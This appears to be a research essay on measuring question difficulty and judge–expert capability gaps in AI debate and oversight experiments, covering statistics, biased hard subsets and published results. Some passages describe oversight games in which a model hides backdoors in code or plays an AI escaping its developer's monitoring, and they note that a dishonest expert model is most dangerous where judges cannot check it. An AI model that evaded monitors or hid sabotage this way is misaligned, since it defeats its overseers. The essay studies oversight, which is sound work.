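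The simplest summary is the share of models that answered correctly. Item response theory, a method from educational testing, instead estimates the difficulty of every question and the ability of every test-taker together. In its two-parameter model, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the ability of the person or model and b is the difficulty of the question, measured on the same scale. When θ equals b, the probability is 50%. The question's discrimination, a, determines how steeply the probability rises with ability. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so analysts often set the panel's average ability to 0 and the standard deviation to 1.

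Suppose a judge has ability 0.5, an expert model has ability 2.5, and a question has difficulty 1.5 and discrimination 1.5. For the judge, a(θ − b) is −1.5, so the probability of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^1.5), or about 18%. For the expert model, a(θ − b) is +1.5, so the probability is about 82%.

That version suits questions with free-form answers. Two-option questions need a guessing floor of 50%:

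P = 0.5 + 0.5 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

The judge now scores about 59% and the expert model about 91%, and b is the ability at which accuracy reaches 75%. If an analyst left out the floor and fitted the first formula to the judge's 59%, with the same ability and discrimination, the estimated difficulty would be about 0.25 instead of 1.5, so a question well beyond the judge would look slightly easy for it.

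The next table adds an easier and a harder question with the same discrimination.

| Difficulty (b) | Judge, free answer | Expert, free answer | Judge, two options | Expert, two options |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 90% | 99% | 95% | 100% |
| 1.5 | 18% | 82% | 59% | 91% |
| 4 | 1% | 10% | 50% | 55% |

The difference in ability is the same in every row, but with free-form answers the accuracy gap is about 64 points on the middle question and only 9 on the others. With two answer options, the gaps are half as large.

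Near the 50% floor, the judge's own answers contain almost no information about difficulty. This judge would score 52.4% on a question with difficulty 2.5 and 50.6% on one with difficulty 3.5. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence would take about 6,000 independent answers to each. A panel that includes stronger models can separate them with far fewer answers, because those models aren't guessing. The floor also rules out accuracy below 50%, so the formula fits badly when a tempting wrong answer makes the judge do worse than chance.

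Kordi and colleagues use the one-parameter version, or Rasch model, which gives every question the same discrimination. If every model answers every question, it ranks the questions in the same order as the share of correct answers would. It improves on that share mainly when different models have answered different questions, because it adjusts for which models answered each question. *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (2026) explains that adding discrimination allows some questions to be more informative than others. Negative discrimination means that stronger models do worse on the question, often because the answer key is wrong.

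Both versions assume a single scale of ability, which doesn't fit a judge who is strong in law and weak in chemistry. Experimenters with mixed question sets may need a separate scale for each subject. Related models also tend to share blind spots, so a panel of 5,000 is probably less varied than 5,000 unrelated models would be.

### How far the measures agree

Hase and colleagues compared seven measures of question difficulty: school grade level, an expert's rating, the type of thinking required, question length, answer length, number of reasoning steps, and a score based on how well four smaller language models could learn to answer the question. Correlations between the measures were fairly low, but a large model's accuracy fell as difficulty rose on almost all of them.

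These two findings are compatible. Suppose accuracy is 75% on the easier half of a question set and 60% on the harder half. A graph would show a convincing decline, but the correlation between the difficulty label and whether the model answers correctly would be only 0.16. A measure can therefore pass the usual check, that accuracy falls as difficulty rises, and still predict poorly whether the model will answer a particular question correctly.

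Kordi and colleagues compared their panel-based scores with similar human-oriented measures. The highest correlation was 0.56, for answer length on MATH, a set of competition problems. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam questions, answer length had a correlation of −0.28, so questions with longer answers tended to be easier for models. The number of reasoning steps had a correlation of 0.49 on GSM8k and −0.08 on MATH. *RIDE* reports that contest ratings had a correlation of −0.52 with models' average accuracy and 0.34 with a difficulty score estimated from 35 models.

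The most direct comparison uses exam questions that many students have answered. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) fitted a Rasch model to the answers of 21 language models and compared the resulting difficulty estimates with difficulty in real student trials. The correlation was 0.13 for medical licensing questions, about 0.3 for two sets of reading questions and 0.39 for SAT mathematics. *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?* (2025) also found mostly low correlations between the probability a model assigns to the correct answer and how often people get the question right, although some of its question sets were small.

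Asking a model how hard a question is doesn't give a reliable measure of difficulty. Li and colleagues showed models each question with its correct answer, and the models' ratings had an average correlation of 0.28 with difficulty for students. GPT-5 (0.34) did worse than the older GPT-4.1 (0.44), and the stronger models tended to overestimate students. The ratings were not much better at predicting the models' own mistakes. When one question that a model got wrong was paired with one that it got right, the model had rated the one it got wrong as harder only about 56% of the time.

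Two studies whose difficulty measures correlate at 0.3 can disagree substantially about which questions are hard. If both measures are roughly normally distributed, just under half of the hardest third on one will be in the hardest third on the other, compared with a third if the measures were unrelated. One study could report that debate helps on hard questions and another that it doesn't, and both could be right because their hard questions are mostly different.

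The choice of difficulty measure may partly explain a disagreement about whether models trained on easy questions do well on hard ones. Hase and colleagues found that training on easy questions gave 70% to 100% of the benefit of training on hard ones when models were tested on hard questions. Kordi and colleagues found that the benefit faded quickly as the difference in difficulty grew. Kordi and colleagues attribute the disagreement partly to their panel-based measure and finer divisions of difficulty. They may be right, but the training also differed. Hase and colleagues' main results come from putting about ten examples in the prompt, while Kordi and colleagues retrained all of the model's parameters. To tell how much the difficulty measure contributed, someone would need to run the same training under both measures.

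### Fixed bins or a continuous scale

Once each question has a difficulty score, experimenters can sort the questions into bins or treat difficulty as a continuous scale. Binned results are easy to read and require no assumption about how the protocol effect changes with difficulty, but binning discards information. With a cutoff at 60% unaided accuracy, questions at 59% and 61% go into different bins, while questions at 10% and 59% count as equally hard.

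Using more bins shows more detail but leaves fewer questions in each. Hase and colleagues put the cutoffs for several measures at the 30th and 70th percentiles, which gives three bins, while Zhou and colleagues use four equal groups and Kordi and colleagues use ten. Ten bins can reveal a reversal at the hardest end that three would hide. But Kordi and colleagues' smallest set has 756 questions, which leaves about 76 per bin and a standard error of up to 6 percentage points on each accuracy figure. Most human debate experiments are smaller, so ten bins would give them larger standard errors.

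A question's percentile bin depends on the other questions in the set. The hardest tenth of a set of primary-school science questions may be easier than the easiest tenth of a set of olympiad problems. A threshold that doesn't depend on the set, such as "the judge alone answers correctly less than 60% of the time", allows comparison between studies that use the same judge and question format.

A continuous analysis estimates the protocol effect as a function of difficulty, so it uses every question and needs no cutoff, but it can mislead if the assumed shape is wrong. A straight line fitted to many easy questions and few hard ones can predict a steady decline or gain at difficulties where there is almost no evidence. Using the continuous scale for the main estimate and plotting a few bins beside it avoids most of this problem, because readers can see whether the line fits and how many questions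 support each end. Experimenters should choose the bins before they see the results, because with enough possible cutoffs, one of them will make almost any protocol look good on hard questions.

### Matching the measure to the claim

The best measure of question difficulty depends on the kind of claim the researchers want to make.

| Claim about the protocol | Suitable measure |
|---|---|
| It helps on questions the judge can't answer alone | Judge's unaided accuracy, from separate attempts |
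| It helps when the judge can't tell whether an answer is right | Judge's accuracy at labelling proposed answers, without arguments |
| It still works near the limit of the expert model's ability | Expert model's solve rate |
| It lets non-specialists supervise specialist work | Non-experts with web access compared with specialists |
| It works when the evidence is spread through a long text | Amount of text needed, from several careful raters |
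| It works on questions that are hard for models in general | Difficulty estimated from a panel of models |

A time limit like the one in QuALITY-HARD best supports claims about judges who are short of time. Contest ratings, the number of reasoning steps and question length are convenient fallbacks, but they first need checking against the actual judge's performance. Because the measures agree so little, a result that holds under two of them is much more convincing than a result that holds under only one.

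### Why a measure built on older models ages

A panel-based measure can become outdated because new models improve more at some tasks than at others. If they improved by the same amount at everything, their abilities (θ) would rise and the difficulties (b) would stay the same. But developers may train a new generation heavily on mathematics and hardly at all on reading long stories, which would make mathematics questions easier relative to questions about stories. Some questions also leak into training data and become easy for models that have memorized them. Kordi and colleagues acknowledge that changes in models' capabilities could alter their difficulty scores.

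Replacing a panel's weaker models with newer ones also makes the panel worse at separating questions by difficulty. In Li and colleagues' study, at least 90% of the models correctly answered 75.6% of the medical licensing questions, and 70.4% of the third that students found hardest. When nearly every model gets a question right, the results don't distinguish a slightly easy question from an extremely easy one, so the ranking of such questions is mostly noise.

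Old difficulty scores can remain useful for new models. Kordi and colleagues tested their difficulty bins on Qwen3 models, which weren't used to estimate difficulty, and accuracy still fell steadily from the easiest bin to the hardest. The overall order therefore held for at least one new model family, although individual questions may have changed position.

Measures based on people also change, though probably more slowly. A non-expert who searches the web in 2026 will often find an answer written by a language model, which was much less likely when Rein and colleagues tested GPQA, so repeating their procedure today could produce a different set of hard questions. Experimenters who reuse an old hard subset should first run the current judge on it without help. Papers that publish difficulty scores should include the date, the names of the models or the type of people tested, and the individual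 answers, so that others can re-estimate the scores.

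## How a badly chosen hard subset produces false effects

The quickest way to find the questions a judge can't answer is to run the judge once without help and collect its mistakes. If a paper also uses that run to measure unaided accuracy, the judge scores zero on the hard questions by construction, and a protocol that does nothing will appear to greatly improve accuracy on them.

### Regression to the mean

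Suppose a judge has a 70% chance of answering each of 1,000 questions correctly, so no question is harder than any other. In one unaided run, the judge misses about 300 of them, and the experimenters call these hard. They then test a useless protocol, which leaves the judge's chance at 70% on every question.

| Group | Questions | First run, unaided | Second run, with protocol | Apparent effect (points) |
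|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Hard" | 300 | 0% | 70% | +70 |
| "Easy" | 700 | 100% | 70% | −30 |
| All | 1,000 | 70% | 70% | 0 |

The judge was unlucky on 300 questions and lucky on 700, and luck doesn't carry over to a second run. The overall average is correct, so breaking the results down by difficulty made them less accurate.

The problem remains when questions differ in difficulty, as real ones do. Suppose the judge has a 90% chance of answering correctly on half of the questions and a 50% chance on the other half. It then gets about 300 wrong in the first run, 250 of them from the harder half. The judge's true accuracy is about 57% on those 300 and 76% on the rest, so the "hard" label does pick up some real difficulty. But the judge's first-run score on those 300 is 0%, so the useless protocol appears to add 57 points.

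Repeated sampling shrinks the false effect but doesn't remove it. Suppose the earlier judge, with a 70% chance of answering any question correctly, attempts each question eight times, and a question counts as hard if at most four attempts are right. About 19% of the questions qualify, and the judge's average score on them in those attempts is about 45%. With a useless protocol, the judge would still score about 70% on new attempts, a false gain of about 25 points. With 64 attempts and a cutoff of 60% correct, about one question in twenty qualifies, and the false gain is about 12 points.

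The full remedy is to use one set of unaided runs to decide which questions are hard and a fresh unaided run to measure the baseline. In the example, the judge would score 70% on the "hard" questions in both the new baseline and the protocol run. If unaided runs are scarce, experimenters can sort the questions with one half of them and measure the baseline with the other, then swap the halves and average the results. *Efficient Benchmarking in Production* (2026), a study of how to test an AI agent on fewer questions, estimates difficulty from a set of calibration runs before dividing the questions into strata. If the judges are human, some can supply the difficulty labels and others the baseline.

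Separate runs remove the bias but don't make the labels accurate. If a protocol adds 20 points on the 50% questions in the earlier set and nothing on the 90% questions, labels from a single run would make it appear to add about 17 points on questions labeled hard and 7 on those labeled easy, which is about half the true difference. Running more attempts per question does reduce this error, because it makes the labels more accurate.

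Experimenters can test their sorting with little extra work by treating a second unaided run as if it were an oversight protocol. If any stratum then shows an effect larger than chance would produce, the sorting created it.

A related false effect appears when judges answer, read a debate and answer again, and the hard subset is defined as the questions they first got wrong. Accuracy on those questions starts at zero, so it can't fall, and even a judge who flips a coin the second time will show a gain. Similarly, the debate can't appear to help on questions the judges first got right, because accuracy there starts at 100%.

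### Groups that the protocol itself creates

Measures taken from the transcripts, such as the judge's confidence after the debate, the number of rounds, or whether the debaters disagreed, depend on what happened in the debate. Researchers without a difficulty score may be tempted to use them instead.

Suppose every question is equally hard and the judge scores 60% unaided. On a random half of the questions, the debaters find decisive evidence, and the judge becomes confident and scores 90%. On the other half they find none, and the judge stays unsure and scores 60%. Debate adds 15 points on average, but grouping the questions by the judge's final confidence shows a gain of 30 points on "easy" questions and none on "hard" ones. This grouping would mislead a reader into concluding that debate fails on hard questions, because it labels the questions on which debate happened to fail as hard.

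Choosing the hard subset by length has the same defect when the judge decides when to stop, because the long debates are the ones whose early rounds didn't lead the judge to a decision. Long consultancies will also cover different questions from long debates, so a difference in their results could come from the questions as well as the protocols.

Disagreement is a poor way to group questions in a design like that of Elasky and colleagues, where a critic reads a proposed solution and says whether it is correct. A better critic would object to different solutions, so which questions count as disputed depends on the critic whose value the experiment is meant to measure. Experimenters who want to use disagreement can ask two models for their answers before any debate starts and record whether the answers match.

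Elasky and colleagues split their results by whether the proposed solution was correct. This is legitimate because they generated each solution once and reused it under every protocol. If each protocol had produced its own solutions, the same problem could have counted as "solution correct" under debate and "solution wrong" under consultancy. In their Qwen3.5 pairing with the larger judge, adding the critic's opening statement cut the judge's endorsement of wrong solutions by 35.0 percentage points and raised its endorsement of correct ones by 1.8. In their Claude Opus pairing, the judge's endorsement rose by 33.3 points for correct solutions and by 8.5 for wrong ones.

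In all of these cases, a grouping is safe if the experimenters could have assigned every question to a group before the protocol began.

### When the expert model is wrong

Whether the expert model knows the answer passes that test, but it is correlated with difficulty. This matters in the open-role experiments by Kenton and colleagues, where the open consultancies are the assigned consultancies in which the consultant happened to be defending its own answer. That answer was correct on 88% of questions with a hidden text, 84% of text-only questions without one, and 71% of questions with images.

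When the consultant argued for the correct answer, judges were about equally accurate whether it had chosen that answer or been assigned it. When it argued for the wrong answer, judges were less accurate if it had chosen the answer itself. Kenton and colleagues therefore suspect that the questions the consultant gets wrong are harder, whereas the assignment of answers is unrelated to difficulty.

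The consultant had the same instructions in both cases, so freedom to choose which answer to argue for can't explain a difference in its arguments. Whatever lowered the judges' accuracy must come with the questions, but it may not be their difficulty. The consultant may argue better for an answer it would give anyway, the wrong option may be unusually tempting, or the answer key may be wrong.

The comparison also understates the difference between questions the consultant gets right and those it gets wrong, because the assigned set contains both. If the consultant got 84% of questions right and judges were 20 points less accurate with chosen wrong answers than with assigned ones, that difference would be about 24 points.

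Researchers could see how much difficulty explains by grouping questions by both the judge's unaided accuracy, measured in separate attempts, and whether the consultant's own answer was right. The invented figures below give the judge's accuracy when the consultant argues for the wrong answer.

| Consultant's own answer | Difficulty for judge | Share of row's group | Accuracy if only difficulty matters | Accuracy if only the consultant's own answer matters |
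|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Easy | 70% | 60% | 51% |
| Right | Hard | 30% | 30% | 51% |
| Wrong | Easy | 20% | 60% | 36% |
| Wrong | Hard | 80% | 30% | 36% |

Both explanations predict averages of 51% when the consultant's own answer is right and 36% when it is wrong, so we have to compare the individual rows to tell them apart. If only difficulty matters, judges resist a mistaken consultant on easy questions as well as they resist one arguing for a wrong answer it doesn't believe. If the consultant's own answer matters, its real mistakes mislead judges even on questions they would normally find easy, which is worse for oversight.

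Splitting the consultant's wrong answers in the existing data by difficulty would leave few questions in each group. With 128 questions per task, the consultant got only about 100 text-only questions wrong, along with about 46 that had a hidden text and 37 with images.

The open-role comparison between debate and consultancy is cleaner, because Kenton and colleagues used the same direct answers to decide which side the model had chosen in each protocol. Judges were much more accurate with an opposing debater than with a consultant alone when the model had chosen wrongly, and slightly less accurate when it had chosen correctly. Open consultancy still had the higher overall accuracy on questions with a hidden text. This can happen because, when the model is right 88% of the time, losing one point on the questions it gets right cancels a gain of about seven points on the rest.

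### Wrong answer keys

Some questions look hard because the answer key is wrong or the question has two reasonable readings. TruthfulQA is a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. Kenton and colleagues examined 12 TruthfulQA debates in which their strongest judge had chosen the wrong answer, and found that the question was ambiguous in six of them.

Questions with wrong answer keys tend to be concentrated in a hard subset, as they were in the hard half of QuALITY. Suppose 40 of 1,000 two-option questions have the wrong option marked as correct, and the hard subset consists of the questions a judge usually gets wrong in repeated unaided attempts. The judge usually misses 160 of the 960 sound questions. It is also usually marked wrong on 32 of the 40 flawed ones, because it picks the option that is actually correct. The hard subset therefore contains 192 questions, and one in six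 has a wrong key, compared with one in 25 overall. A judge that always picked the correct option would score 83% on the hard subset and 99% on the other questions.

Suppose a protocol raises accuracy on the sound hard questions from 30% to 60%, and the judge keeps giving the real answer to the flawed ones. Measured accuracy rises from 25% to 50%, which understates the 30-point gain by five points. A second protocol leaves accuracy on the sound questions at 30% but causes the judge to abandon the real answer on half of the flawed ones. Measured accuracy still rises by eight points, to 33%, because the protocol misled the judge.

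Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured this concentration of errors in ImageNet, a standard set of labelled photographs whose 50,000 validation images people have since relabelled. The original labels were wrong for 11.1% of all the images, 28% of those that one common classifier missed, and 61% of those that all 66 classifiers missed. Only 11% of that last group were correctly labelled images of a single object, which is what a benchmark builder would want. When the classifiers saw eight new random crops of these images, they gave the original label only 0.7% of the time. Repeated sampling, which reduces regression to the mean, therefore doesn't fix the problem of wrong labels, and a stricter definition of "hard" increases their share.

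Text benchmarks give similar but more mixed evidence. For *BioEVAL* (2026), a set of bioengineering questions, specialists reviewed a shuffled list of the 20 questions that the fewest of 21 models had answered correctly and 20 that every model had. They recommended revising or removing 16 of the hardest and 5 of the easiest, but wanted to remove only two outright, so most of the flagged hard questions were repairable. *Physics* (2025), a benchmark of university problems, found far fewer errors. After a full audit, it looked for problems on which two models had missed the reference answer in the same way, and confirmed six errors among the 122 problems checked. A careful first audit seems to remove most errors.

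Wrong answer keys are especially harmful in debate, because the debater labelled dishonest is then defending the truth. If debate works, the judge sides with that debater and is marked wrong. Elasky and colleagues found a similar problem in BigCodeBench, a set of 1,140 programming tasks graded by automated tests. One task asks for a series covering a date range, including both end dates. For 1 to 10 January that is ten days, but the tests require nine. Both debaters wrote code that returned ten, the judge accepted it, and it failed the tests. In earlier experiments on this set, judges endorsed 90% of failing solutions under debate and 30% when they saw the solution alone, which the researchers attribute to faulty specifications and tests. Their audit flagged 646 of the tasks, but language models did most of the flagging, so that figure is not a verified error rate.

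### Auditing the hard questions

*How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (2026) sorts apparent mistakes into three types. A *model error* is a wrong answer to a sound question, and only errors of this type should count against a judge. A *grader error* is a right answer marked wrong, often because it is written in a different but equivalent mathematical form. A *benchmark error* is a defect in the question or its reference answer, such as a missing assumption.

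Missing context is easy to overlook. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) checked the multiple-choice statistics questions that at most one model had answered correctly. It found two wrong answer keys, and also questions that depended on an image or on another question the models had not seen.

Reviewers need to check the questions the judge got right as well, because correcting labels only where it was marked wrong will raise any judge's score. Guo rescored the best classifier on part of ImageNet-Hard, a set of images chosen because a model failed them. Accepting labels that people had found, in addition to the original ones, raised its accuracy by 8.0 points. Accepting only the labels people had found raised it by 1.0 point, because some of its earlier successes had matched a wrong label.

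Agreement between models can flag suspicious questions but can't establish the correct answers. In *Execution-grounded evaluation reveals hidden failures in language-model calculations for environmental science* (2026), 27 of 48 runs gave the same wrong value for one problem about gravity, so a majority vote would have made the error the official answer. Statistical models can also help flag suspicious questions. *Lost in Benchmarks?* (2025) estimates a "feasibility" value for each question, separate from its difficulty. Feasibility tends to be low when a question is too vague for even a strong model to settle.

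The reviewers should work from a shuffled list of hard and easy questions, as they did for *BioEVAL*, without knowing how any protocol performed on them. Experimenters can then drop the same flawed questions from every condition and report the results with and without those questions.

### Questions chosen because one model failed them

Benchmark builders often create a hard set by keeping the questions that current models get wrong. *APEX-Accounting* (2026) began with 599 candidate tasks, found that leading models scored too well on them, and kept the groups of tasks on which three named models did worst. This kind of filtering can cause regression to the mean and concentrate flawed questions in the set. It also makes the set depend on the weaknesses of the models used to filter it.

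*Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (Ovcharov, 2026) shows how badly a filter can transfer to a stronger model. The paper used Claude Haiku 4.5 to filter questions from Ukraine's examination for judges, aiming to remove those a model could answer from the four options alone. On the 8,128 questions that remained, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% when shown only the options, below the 25% expected from guessing, while GPT-5.6 scored 51.5%. The filter targeted guessable questions rather than easy ones, but a set filtered for difficulty could fail in the same way, because a stronger model can use clues the filtering model missed or knowledge it lacked.

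Difficulty partly carries over from one model to another. *DRBENCHER* (2026) reports that 78.8% of the questions kept by a filter using one model also survived a filter using a weaker one. The other fifth did not, even though more questions should be hard for a weaker model. *RankLLM* (2026) scored 35,550 questions with a varied panel of 30 models and found only 0.69% whose difficulty came almost entirely from the failures of a single model family. A varied panel therefore offers decent protection against selecting questions that are hard for only one family, which a single filtering model can't provide. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (2021) reports that a filtered set can be unfairly hard for models built on the same pretrained model as the filter.

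In an oversight experiment, filtering questions can distort the capability gap. Suppose the expert model reliably answers 80% of a question set and the judge 60%, and their mistakes are unrelated. If the experimenters keep only the questions the expert fails, the gap reverses, because the expert scores zero and the judge still scores 60%. Filtering against the judge makes that judge look weaker than it is, and a study comparing several judges on the same questions will exaggerate the gap between it and the others. Experimenters can avoid both problems by filtering with models that take no other part in the study, then re-measuring the unaided accuracy of the judge and the expert on the remaining questions.

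## Measuring the capability gap, and what experiments that varied it found

The capability gap between a judge and an expert model can be large on one task and almost zero on another, so its size depends on how experimenters measure it.

*Benchmark rank* is the measure of the gap that takes the least work. Carro and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.5 as the debater and chose model judges that rank below it on public leaderboards. They count the leaderboards' breadth as an advantage, because a debater needs persuasive skill as well as knowledge. But a rank doesn't show how far apart two models are, the order can change from task to task, and human judges have no rank. The researchers therefore also recorded each judge's accuracy before the debate. They didn't report the debater's accuracy on the same questions, so readers can't calculate the gap in percentage points.

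*Elo difference* does have a size. Elo ratings come from chess and turn wins and losses into a number for each player. If the judge is rated J and the expert model E, the judge's expected share of wins is

P = 1 / (1 + 10^((E − J)/400))

A judge with the same rating as the model should win 50% of the time, and a judge 400 points behind should win about 9% of the time. The meaning of a point depends on both the scale and the contest, though. Kenton and colleagues divide the rating gap by 500 instead of 400 when they rate debaters, so on their scale a player 400 points behind should win about 14% of the time. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measure general ability with ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, but they acknowledge that those votes may partly reflect what people like rather than how capable a model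 is.

The *difference in solve rates* is the expert model's accuracy on the study's questions minus the judge's accuracy. It is specific to the task and easy to interpret, but it only measures the ability to solve questions. When the judge has to check a proposed answer, the equivalent measure is the difference in how accurately the two models label answers as correct or incorrect.

The *per-question gap* applies the same subtraction to each question. If the expert model has a chance eᵢ of answering question i correctly and the judge has a chance uᵢ, the gap is eᵢ − uᵢ. The average gap over all questions equals the difference in solve rates. Experimenters can estimate both chances from repeated attempts, but the difference is noisier than either estimate. Its standard error can reach about 9 percentage points with 64 attempts by each model, and 25 points with eight. If questions are sorted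 by this gap, the baseline has to come from separate attempts, as with any other way of sorting.

### Questions that only the expert model can answer

A per-question gap of zero can mean that the judge and the expert model both always get the question right or that both are guessing. To tell these cases apart, experimenters can sort questions by whether each model can answer them alone. In an invented example, the expert model can answer 85% of the questions and the judge can answer 60%.

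| | Expert model can answer | Expert model can't answer |
|---|---|---|
| Judge can answer | 55% of questions | 5% of questions |
| Judge can't answer | 30% of questions | 10% of questions |

Scalable oversight is meant for the 30% of questions that only the expert model can answer. A dishonest expert is also most dangerous on these questions, because it knows the answer and the judge can't independently check what it says. On the 60% that the judge can answer alone, a protocol can help little and may lead the judge to abandon a correct answer. On the 10% that neither can answer, the expert has no reliable knowledge for the protocol to elicit, although a debate might still expose a bad argument.

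The difference in solve rates equals the share of questions that only the expert model can answer minus the share that only the judge can answer, here 30 − 5 = 25 points. With the same solve rates of 85% and 60%, the share that only the expert can answer could be anywhere from 25% to 40%, depending on how much the two models' mistakes overlap. That share affects how impressive a result is. If debate raises overall accuracy by ten points and the whole gain comes from questions only the expert can answer, accuracy on them has risen by 40 points if they make up 25% of the set, and by 25 points if they make up 40%.

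Models answer some questions correctly only some of the time, so the table needs cutoffs. On two-option questions, "can answer" might mean correct on at least 80% of repeated attempts and "can't answer" correct on at most 60%, with the questions in between reported separately.

### Four judges and the same debaters

Kenton and colleagues (2024) varied the gap by changing the judge. Gemini Pro 1.5 argued both sides of every debate, and the judges were Gemma 7B, GPT-3.5, Gemini Pro 1.0 and Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. Each of the nine tasks had 128 questions. Three tasks hid a text from the judge, five were text-only with nothing hidden, and one used images. The table compares debate with the same judge answering alone.

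| Judge | Tasks with a hidden text | Text-only tasks with nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B (weakest) | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Better (p = 0.037) |
| Gemini Pro 1.0 | Better | No significant difference (p = 0.10) |
| Gemini Pro 1.5 (same model as the debaters) | Better | Worse |

Debate made Gemini Pro 1.5 a more accurate judge when the debaters were copies of itself that had read a text it hadn't. There was no skill gap, but the debaters' quotations from the text could give the judge information it lacked. When the debaters had no extra information, debate made it less accurate. On the image questions, which only Gemini Pro 1.5 could judge, debate made no significant difference. Every judge did best when it read the hidden text itself.

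The right-hand column suggests that debate needs a moderate gap, because a judge equal to the debaters has nothing to learn from them and a much weaker one can't follow the argument. Kenton and colleagues interpret their results this way, and regard GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro 1.0 as the most informative judges. But the evidence for a benefit at a moderate gap is thin. Those two judges were about equally capable, and only one showed a significant gain, with a p-value that wouldn't survive a standard correction for testing four judges. The losses at either end could also have another explanation. Kenton and colleagues suspect that judging a debate is an unfamiliar task for models, which developers tune to answer questions directly, and this could hurt a judge of any ability.

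They also changed the debaters while keeping Gemini Pro 1.5 as the judge. In one-round debates, stronger debaters led to somewhat higher judge accuracy on tasks where the text was hidden from the judge. On the other text-only tasks, the choice of debater made little difference. So widening the capability gap with a stronger expert model seems to be less of a problem than widening it with a weaker judge.

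### Widening the gap from either side

Engels and colleagues studied both sides of the gap by having language models play four games. In each game, a player called the Guard tries to maintain oversight and a player called Houdini tries to defeat it.

- In Mafia, five villagers (the Guards) try to identify one hidden killer, who eliminates a villager each night.
- In Debate, the judge is the Guard and the debaters are the Houdinis.
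- In Backdoor Code, Houdini hides a malfunction in a working program, and the Guard inspects the code.
- In Wargames, Houdini plays an AI trying to escape from the company that built it, and the Guard plays the company's monitoring system. A third model narrates and decides whether the AI escaped.

Each model received separate Elo ratings as Guard and as Houdini. The researchers then plotted these game ratings against the models' general ratings and fitted a curve with three parts:

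E(g) = E₁ + α[max(0, g − g₁) − max(0, g − g₂)]

Here g is the general rating. Below g₁ the model can't play the game properly, and its game rating stays at E₁. Between g₁ and g₂, each extra point of general rating adds α points to the game rating. Above g₂ the model has mastered the game, and a higher general rating no longer raises its game rating. Where the data showed no upper plateau, the researchers could choose a simpler fit.

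The slopes varied a lot between games. In Mafia, both ratings rose with general ability, but the Guards' rose faster. In Backdoor Code, the Guards' rating hardly rose, while the Houdinis' rose steeply, mainly because stronger models more often produced a backdoor that worked. Stronger Houdinis were no better at hiding a working backdoor. In Wargames, and in Debate on TruthfulQA questions, Guards improved with general ability while Houdinis stayed roughly level.

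If a debater's game rating doesn't rise with its general ability, the effect of a capability gap depends on whether it comes from a weaker judge or a stronger debater. Suppose a judge reaches the right verdict 75% of the time, and α is 0.5 for judges and zero for debaters. Replacing the judge with one that is 400 general points weaker lowers the judge's game rating by 200 points and its success rate to about 49%. Making the debaters 400 general points stronger leaves the success rate at 75%. A paper that reports a 400-point gap therefore also needs to identify the judge and debater models.

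These ratings measure accuracy under debate rather than the protocol effect. They count every correct verdict, including those the judge would have reached alone, and a stronger model is also likely to know more of the answers in TruthfulQA. QuALITY and a logic task showed a similar pattern, but on BoolQ, a set of yes/no questions about Wikipedia articles, the judges' ratings were mostly flat too.

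Engels and colleagues also estimated how often *nested oversight* would succeed in each of the four games. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a slightly stronger one, which then becomes the trusted model and oversees the next. For a total gap of 400 general points, the estimated success rates were 51.7% for Debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for Backdoor Code and 9.4% for Wargames. These rates fall further when the final system is stronger.

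These figures are success rates for a whole chain of oversight, not for one judge facing a model 400 points above it. Every step in the chain has to succeed, and the number of steps is chosen to give the best overall rate. Suppose the final Houdini is 500 general points above the first Guard, both slopes are 1, and the Houdini's rating in the game is 300 points higher than the Guard's. Overseeing the Houdini directly succeeds about 15% of the time. Adding one intermediate model raises the success rate of each step to 43%, but the overall rate is only about 18% because both steps have to succeed. With two intermediate models, the overall rate falls to about 16%.

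### The critic's advantage over the judge

Elasky and colleagues tested five model pairings, which had larger gaps in solve rate on some tasks than on others. The code tasks were 976 competitive programming problems, and the logic tasks were 120 visual puzzles from ARC-AGI-2. The last three columns are in points of macro-F1. The gain from full debate is relative to open consultancy. The gain from the critic's opening is relative to the score of the judge when the judge sees only the problem and the proposed solution. The critic's lead is the critic's score minus that judge score, calculated here from the error rates in the paper's appendix.

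| Debater and judge | Solve rates (gap) | Critic's lead at labelling | Gain from full debate | Gain from critic's opening alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B and 35B, code | 73.7% and 65.2% (8.5) | 19 | 14.0 | 18.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro and 3 Flash, logic | 62.5% and 12.5% (50.0) | 16 | 14.0 | 17.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.5, logic | 60.5% and 28.8% (31.7) | 12 | 15.7 | 14.0 |
| Qwen3.5-35B and Qwen3-4B, code | 65.2% and 52.0% (13.2) | 1 | −0.2 | 2.3 |
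| gpt-oss-120B and 20B, code | 67.7% and 59.0% (8.7) | −6 | 1.4 | −1.6 |

The gap in solve rates is a poor guide to these results. One code pairing with a gap of 8.5 points gained 14.0, while another with a gap of 13.2 gained nothing. The critic's lead at labelling separates the three pairings that gained from the two that didn't. (The two null results aren't proof of no effect, but the researchers calculate that they probably would have detected gains of more than three to five points.)

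The match is even closer in the last column, where the pairings come in the same order as the critic's lead and the numbers are similar. Some similarity is expected, because in the three pairings that gained, judges who saw the critic's opening scored within three points of the critic. When a judge becomes as accurate as the critic, the gain equals the critic's lead, since both are the critic's score minus the judge's unaided score. An unluckily low unaided score would also raise both figures, and with only 120 logic puzzles, luck could account for several points.

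The table doesn't show whether judges matched the critic by checking its objections or by copying its verdict. If they copied it, the critic is the real supervisor. Elasky and colleagues had Claude Opus review samples of the transcripts and record whether the judge did its own checking before reaching a correct verdict. Judges in the three pairings that gained did so at least 91% of the time when a critic was present. The gpt-oss judge's rate fell from 67–82% without a critic to 16–31% with one, and the small Qwen judge's fell from 61–67% to 25–53%. These rates suggest that the successful judges weren't just copying. But no person has checked Claude's labels, and a model can write out a convincing check of a conclusion it has already accepted.

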